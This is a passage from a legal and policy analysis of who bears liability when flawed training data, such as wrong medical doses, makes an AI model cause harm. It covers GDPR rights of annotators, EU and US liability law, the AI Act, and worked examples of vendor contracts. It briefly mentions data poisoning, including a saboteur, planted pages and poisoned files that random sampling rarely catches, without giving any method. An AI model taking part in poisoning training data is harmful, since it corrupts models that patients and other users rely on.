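An annotator in Europe who loses an account has some legal means of finding out why. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers use these rights, points out that people are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where it allows them, for example with the person's explicit consent, the person can usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

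A system that automatically closed accounts above a certain influence score would probably fall under these rules, because losing an account means losing paid work. The Platform Work Directive goes further and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Having a manager approve whatever the software recommends would defeat the purpose. The manager should examine the labels and know how often the method is wrong.

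Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026) reports an EU Court of Justice ruling that a company can sometimes refuse even a person's first access request as "excessive". The case concerned someone the newsletter calls a "GDPR Hopper", whereas a worker asking why an account was closed has a much more ordinary reason for the request.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, which may show how well these rights work for annotators. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb alleges that Outlier, which has more than 900,000 "freelance" workers, subjects them to invasive tracking and biometric identity checks. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), noyb also alleges that Scale AI never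 answered the workers' requests for their own data.

Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said it discloses its practices to contractors and requires their consent. In early November, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

The allegation about data requests matters most for allocating responsibility. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, describes a claim that trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers reportedly found that the recording could be turned into a video of a whole work session. If both allegations are true, the company could check whether an annotator had taken time over a disputed label, but the annotator could not get the same evidence to defend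 themselves.

Tracing a label to its author requires less surveillance than this. The Chinese standard's logs record who did what and when, which is enough to identify the account behind a label and to notice if somebody labelled 100 medical answers in a minute.

### AI models as annotators

Sometimes the annotator is an AI model, as when GPT-4o graded the answers in Olmo 2's preference data. An investigator can treat the model as a source and calculate its causal share, but a model has no legal duties and no money to pay compensation. Its share should normally pass to the organisation that chose it, wrote its instructions and decided how carefully to check its labels. This is consistent with the Chinese standard, which counts labelling by automated tools as annotation, so the organiser remains responsible for the quality of the labels. If software checks the labels, the standard also requires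 people to check a random sample of the results.

Using an AI annotator is not careless in itself. When Min and colleagues had language models rate answers for flattery, the models' agreement with people was 0.32, not far below the 0.40 between people. The greater danger is that one model's bias can affect every label. If one of 20 human annotators favours flattery, this affects about a twentieth of the labels, and comparing the annotators may expose it. When a single model does all the labelling, there are no other annotators to compare it with. A developer should therefore have people label a random sample independently, and is at fault if it skips this check and misses a bias that the sample would have revealed.

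The company that supplied the model could share the fault if it hid a known bias or changed the model without telling its customers. A human annotator who secretly pastes the tasks into a chatbot is also at fault, because the vendor is paying for a person's judgement. The vendor still has the same duty to review the labels.

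## Applying the rules to data vendors and dataset publishers

An injured patient is unlikely to know which companies supplied a model's training data, so the patient will usually sue the developer. The developer may then try to recover some of what it paid from a data vendor, and the vendor from a subcontractor that did the labelling. A causal share is much more useful in these two later claims than in the patient's claim against the developer.

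| Claim | What the claimant must usually prove | Use of a causal share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against developer | The model was defective or the developer was careless, and this caused the injury | Little, because the developer answers for the whole model |
| Developer against vendor | The vendor broke a promise or duty, and this caused part of the loss | Evidence of how much of the loss came from the vendor's data |
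| Vendor against subcontractor | The subcontractor broke its own contract, and this caused part of what the vendor had to pay | Evidence for dividing the vendor's share |

### Suits against developers

Recent American suits have targeted the companies behind the models, not their data suppliers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky became the first state to take action against an AI chatbot when it sued Character Technologies over its Character.AI service. Michigan Public (2026) reports a class action alleging that people used tools from SpaceXAI and Stability AI to make sexually explicit images of children.

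The plaintiffs in the class action have already added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image generator. Suing whoever supplied the generator's training data would go a step further up the supply chain, but the plaintiffs would have to show that the data made a difference. They would also gain little if the developer could pay the whole claim.

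### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt the rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive still governs older products. However, a substantial modification counts as a new release, so a model released in 2025 could come under the new rules if the developer retrained it in 2027 in a way that created new risks.

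Software is a product under the directive, whether installed or used online, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A model is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. An explanatory recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A developer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that nobody intended the model to give wrong doses.

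Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A patient injured by a wrong dose would qualify. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would need to rely on another law.

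### Whether a dataset is a component

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. If a dataset counts as a component, a patient could sue a data vendor directly without having to prove that the vendor was at fault.

The definition of "component" is broad enough to include datasets. It covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible, raw material or related service" that is part of a product or connected to it. A component doesn't seem to have to be a product in its own right, because one recital sets out a special rule for components that are. Another recital gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, which makes that data supply a component.

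Other parts of the text support the opposite reading. The recitals exclude information and the content of digital files from the meaning of "product", and the directive's test of defectiveness refers only to products. A vendor could also argue that its file was never integrated into the model, because training uses the file to adjust the model's parameters and the developer does not ship the file.

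The EU Court of Justice decided a similar question under the 1985 directive in the 2021 Krone case. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a file of wrong doses is also bad advice. The patient could reply that a training file is meant to shape how software behaves, not to advise a reader.

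A live drug database that a medical chatbot consults for each answer is probably a component, because it closely resembles the traffic data. For a training file that the vendor delivers once, the argument for excluding it as information seems stronger, but only a court can settle the question. Until one does, a developer should not count on patients being able to claim directly from its vendors.

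Even if datasets count as components, a vendor that supplies sound medical answers should not be liable if they become harmful only when combined with someone else's data, because its component is not defective. A component maker also avoids liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. This would help a vendor whose annotators followed a developer's bad guidelines, but the vendor would need the developer's starting model and training settings to prove by retraining that the guidelines caused the defect.

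### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents.

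The evidence can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could therefore order a developer to produce a table showing which supplier provided each batch of training data. It is less clear that a court could order the developer to retrain the model, because that would produce new evidence instead of organising existing evidence. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the developer may struggle to get the vendor's labelling logs.

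The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the patient has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The patient then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity and add that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

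A patient can therefore win without a Shapley calculation or even a retraining check, though a defendant may have more use for them. A vendor sued as a component maker could try to show that the model gives just as many wrong doses after the developer replaces the vendor's file with acceptable data. If another vendor supplied similar bad answers, the court should also ask what happens when the developer replaces both files.

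The presumptions help injured people and anyone who takes over their claims, such as a health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment, but not a developer that has compensated a patient and wants to recover the money from a vendor. The developer has to prove its case under national law and its contract, and a causal share is most useful for this.

### Several liable companies

If the developer and a vendor are both liable, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, and national law governs recourse between them. The directive sets no formula for dividing the loss, so it neither requires nor rules out Shapley shares.

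The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a third party. If a saboteur poisoned the vendor's data, the developer must still pay the patient in full, and can then pursue the saboteur or the vendor. A contract cannot limit the patient's rights either, so a liability cap affects only how the companies share the loss.

A special rule in EU law lets a small software company agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek recourse against it if its software is defective. The rule mentions only software, so a small data vendor that wants the same protection must rely on ordinary contract law.

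Patients have three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable party. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Developers and vendors should keep their delivery records, file hashes and training logs for well over ten years, because recourse claims come even later than patients' claims.

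### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates developers before any harm occurs. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage how it collects, labels and cleans its training data. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply tools, services or components for the system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Annotation plausibly counts as such a service, although the article does not name it.

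Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, and the law firm VdA gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Applies from |
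|---|---|
| Summary of training content for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The same summary for models released before that date | 2 August 2027 |
| Data governance and supplier agreements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Data governance and supplier agreements for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2028 |

The summaries can help an investigator list the main sources of data, but they don't show which source caused a behaviour. Article 10 could matter more in court. Once it applies, a patient could argue that a developer who ignored errors in its medical data broke a mandatory safety rule. If the patient proved this, the court would presume that the model was defective. The duty falls on the provider, so a developer that relies on a vendor's checks should write those checks into the supplier agreement.

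The EU also planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about renewed calls for such a law, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. For now, a claim that a data vendor was careless depends mainly on national law.

### The United States

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that US courts have few precedents for deciding who must pay when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful developers have to be. Some members of the Trump administration nevertheless argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. The debate is mostly about whether the developer or the customer using the model should pay, and it rarely covers data suppliers.

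A patient who sued a data vendor for negligence would first have to show that the vendor owed patients a duty of care, which may be difficult when the vendor's product is information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Medical answers that a vendor made specifically to train a chatbot seem closer to the charts, while a web page written for human readers is closer to the encyclopedia.

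American product liability law also generally protects the maker of a sound component, unless the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into the final product. Under this rule, a vendor that only delivers correct answers would be safer than one that also helps the developer decide how to mix those answers with other data.

The developer's claim against the vendor usually depends more on their contract than on negligence law, because most states restrict negligence claims between contracting parties for purely financial losses. The developer must show what the vendor promised, that the vendor broke the promise and that this caused the loss. It may also be able to make the vendor contribute to the patient's damages, but generally only if the vendor would have been liable to the patient too.

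California's Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Claimants can use these summaries, like the EU's, to decide where to start looking, but the summaries do not establish causation.

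Several bills in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable:

- The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Targeted News Service carried the sponsors' announcement of the draft text on 2 December 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
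- The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.

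Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states could build on (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If any of these bills became law, developers would probably pay more claims and so have more reason to seek reimbursement from their vendors.

### What vendor contracts promise

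A developer can recover money for a broken promise only if the promise is part of the contract. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022), in effect from May to December 2022, bound customers who signed an order form or clicked "I agree", and it superseded the parties' other agreements about the services. Under a clause like this, a salesperson's earlier assurance that doctors would check every dose may be worthless unless the contract repeats it. Appen's terms (2022) cover services such as collecting, cleaning and labelling data, but leave the details to a separate statement of work, which is the natural place to set an error limit and specify who will review the labels.

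Four kinds of clause largely determine whether a vendor pays for harmful data.

**Warranties** are promises about the vendor's work. If the vendor promises to label data with professional care, the developer must prove carelessness to show a breach, but if it promises that no more than 0.1% of the doses will be wrong, the developer only has to count the errors, whatever caused them. Proving either breach doesn't establish how much harm the errors did, so the developer may still need a retraining check.

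**Indemnities** are promises to reimburse the other party for certain claims, such as those brought by patients. A vendor that covers claims "arising from" its data may have to pay for a whole loss, even if other sources contributed to it. If the vendor covers claims only "to the extent caused by" its data, someone has to measure that extent, for example with a Shapley share.

**Liability caps** limit what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a set period. Many legal systems won't enforce a cap to protect a party that caused harm on purpose, so a vendor that planted bad examples could owe the full amount.

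Audit rights let one party inspect the other's records. Developers want to see labelling logs and reviewers' qualifications. A vendor that agrees to pay according to its causal share needs its own right to inspect the starting model, the other data and the training settings. Without it, the vendor has to accept the developer's calculation of that share on trust.

### Vendors and their subcontractors

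A vendor that subcontracts labelling usually remains responsible to the developer for the result. It can recover from the subcontractor only what their contract allows. Suppose the vendor owes the developer 2 million, and the subcontractor wrote all the bad answers but capped its liability at 50,000. The vendor bears the remaining 1.95 million. It can avoid this gap by holding the subcontractor to the same error limits, review duties and liability caps that it agreed with the developer.

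If several subcontractors worked on the same file, the investigator can divide the vendor's causal share among them, as with annotators. But the vendor should remain responsible for the part of the loss caused by its own failure to review their work.

### Free datasets and scraped pages

People who publish datasets for free usually promise much less than paid vendors do. Under common open licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, they provide the material as is and disclaim warranties. A developer that trains on such a dataset has no purchase contract to enforce and could have inspected the data before using it.

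The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's developers, is liable for its defects. The exemption covers software, not datasets, but the same reasoning fits a university or volunteer group that publishes medical questions for research. Even if a dataset counted as a component, a publisher that never supplied it commercially could argue that it had not placed anything on the market.

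Publishing a dataset for free doesn't always exempt the publisher from liability, because the directive also covers products that companies give away as part of their business. An annotation firm that publishes a free dataset to attract customers is therefore more exposed than a volunteer group. A vendor that cleans up a free dataset and sells it should be treated like any other vendor, because the buyer is paying for checks that the original publisher never promised.

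A publisher that gives its dataset away can still be at fault if it learns that the data contains dangerous doses and leaves the file online without a warning. A reasonable publisher would describe how it collected the data, list known problems, keep old versions identifiable and announce corrections. A developer that ignores a published correction should bear most of the responsibility for any harm that follows.

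Writers of scraped pages are further removed from the harm, since they have no contract with the developer and probably owe its patients no duty. The case against holding them responsible is even stronger if they had asked crawlers to stay off their sites. But anyone who plants pages to corrupt models should be treated as a poisoner.

The same wrong dose in training data can lead to different legal results depending on where it came from. If the developer bought the data, the vendor may have to reimburse part of the loss. If the data came from a free dataset or a forum, the developer will usually bear that part itself. The developer therefore has good reason to check free data more carefully than data that comes with a warranty.

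### Four contracts applied to one loss

Suppose a developer has paid patients 3 million for injuries from wrong doses and wants to recover some of it from a vendor. The vendor charged 400,000 for 10,000 medical answers, 1% of which gave a wrong dose. The vendor skipped a review it had promised, and the developer skipped its own pre-release tests, which would have reduced the loss to 1 million. If the vendor's answers had been acceptable, there would have been no loss, even without the tests.

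The result depends on which of four contracts the companies signed:

- Fixed cap: the vendor guarantees the doses but never pays more than its fee.
- Fault only: the vendor reimburses the whole loss if its carelessness caused it, and otherwise pays nothing.
- Shapley share: the vendor pays its causal share, measured against a model trained on acceptable data and tested before release.
- Quality checks on delivery: the developer has 30 days to check the file, and the vendor must replace it if it fails. After that, the developer bears any loss unless the vendor knew about the errors and hid them.

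The last column of the table changes one fact. The vendor carries out the review properly, but the reviewers miss the errors.

| Contract | Vendor pays if it skipped the review | Vendor pays if a careful review missed the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Fault only | 3 million | 0 |
| Shapley share | 2 million | 2 million |
| Quality checks, if the developer accepts the file unchecked | 0 | 0 |

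The fixed cap is the easiest to insure and apply, but it can make carelessness profitable. Suppose a review that removes the errors costs 50,000, and leaving them in creates a one-in-ten chance of a 3 million loss. Under the cap, skipping the review costs the vendor 40,000 on average, which is less than the review itself. Skipping it would cost an average of 300,000 under the fault-only contract and 200,000 under the Shapley contract.

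The fault-only contract gives the vendor the strongest incentive, but the vendor's liability for the 3 million depends on whether it can prove that it did the review. The contract also doesn't account for the developer's skipped tests unless it reduces the payment for the developer's carelessness. A vendor that charged 400,000 may go bankrupt before it pays 3 million.

The Shapley contract takes both failures into account. The vendor's errors cause a loss of 1 million if the developer tests the model and 3 million if it doesn't, an average of 2 million. The developer's skipped tests add nothing if the answers are acceptable and 2 million if they aren't, an average of 1 million. But the careful vendor pays as much as the careless one. The companies could avoid this by using properly reviewed data as the baseline, which would reduce the careful vendor's share to zero.

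The parties would also have to agree on exactly how to measure harm. If the rates of harmful answers matched those in the earlier example with sources A and B, measuring harm on a logarithmic scale would raise the vendor's bill to about 2.35 million, and squaring the rates would lower it to 1.75 million. The parties should therefore settle these details in the contract before the vendor delivers anything, and also agree there on who pays for the training runs.

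Of the four designs, only quality checks on delivery could have prevented the injuries. If a doctor checks 300 random answers from a file in which 1% are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At two minutes per answer, this takes ten hours. The checks also give the vendor a reason to review its work. If replacing a rejected file costs 100,000, delivering this one would cost the vendor about 95,000 on average.

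Sampling is much less likely to catch rare or hidden problems. With 20 poisoned files among 80,000, as in most of the CodeTracer tests, a random sample of 300 has only about a 7% chance of including one. A sample also can't reveal harm that arises only when the developer combines the file with other data.

For most purchases, the best contract probably combines delivery checks with liability for skipped reviews and concealed errors, up to a cap that the vendor can insure. Shapley shares are worth calculating only if the loss is large and several parties were at fault. With a cap of three times the fee, the vendor in the example would pay 1.2 million of its 2 million share. The developer, which checked neither the file nor the finished model, would bear the remaining 1.8 million of the loss.
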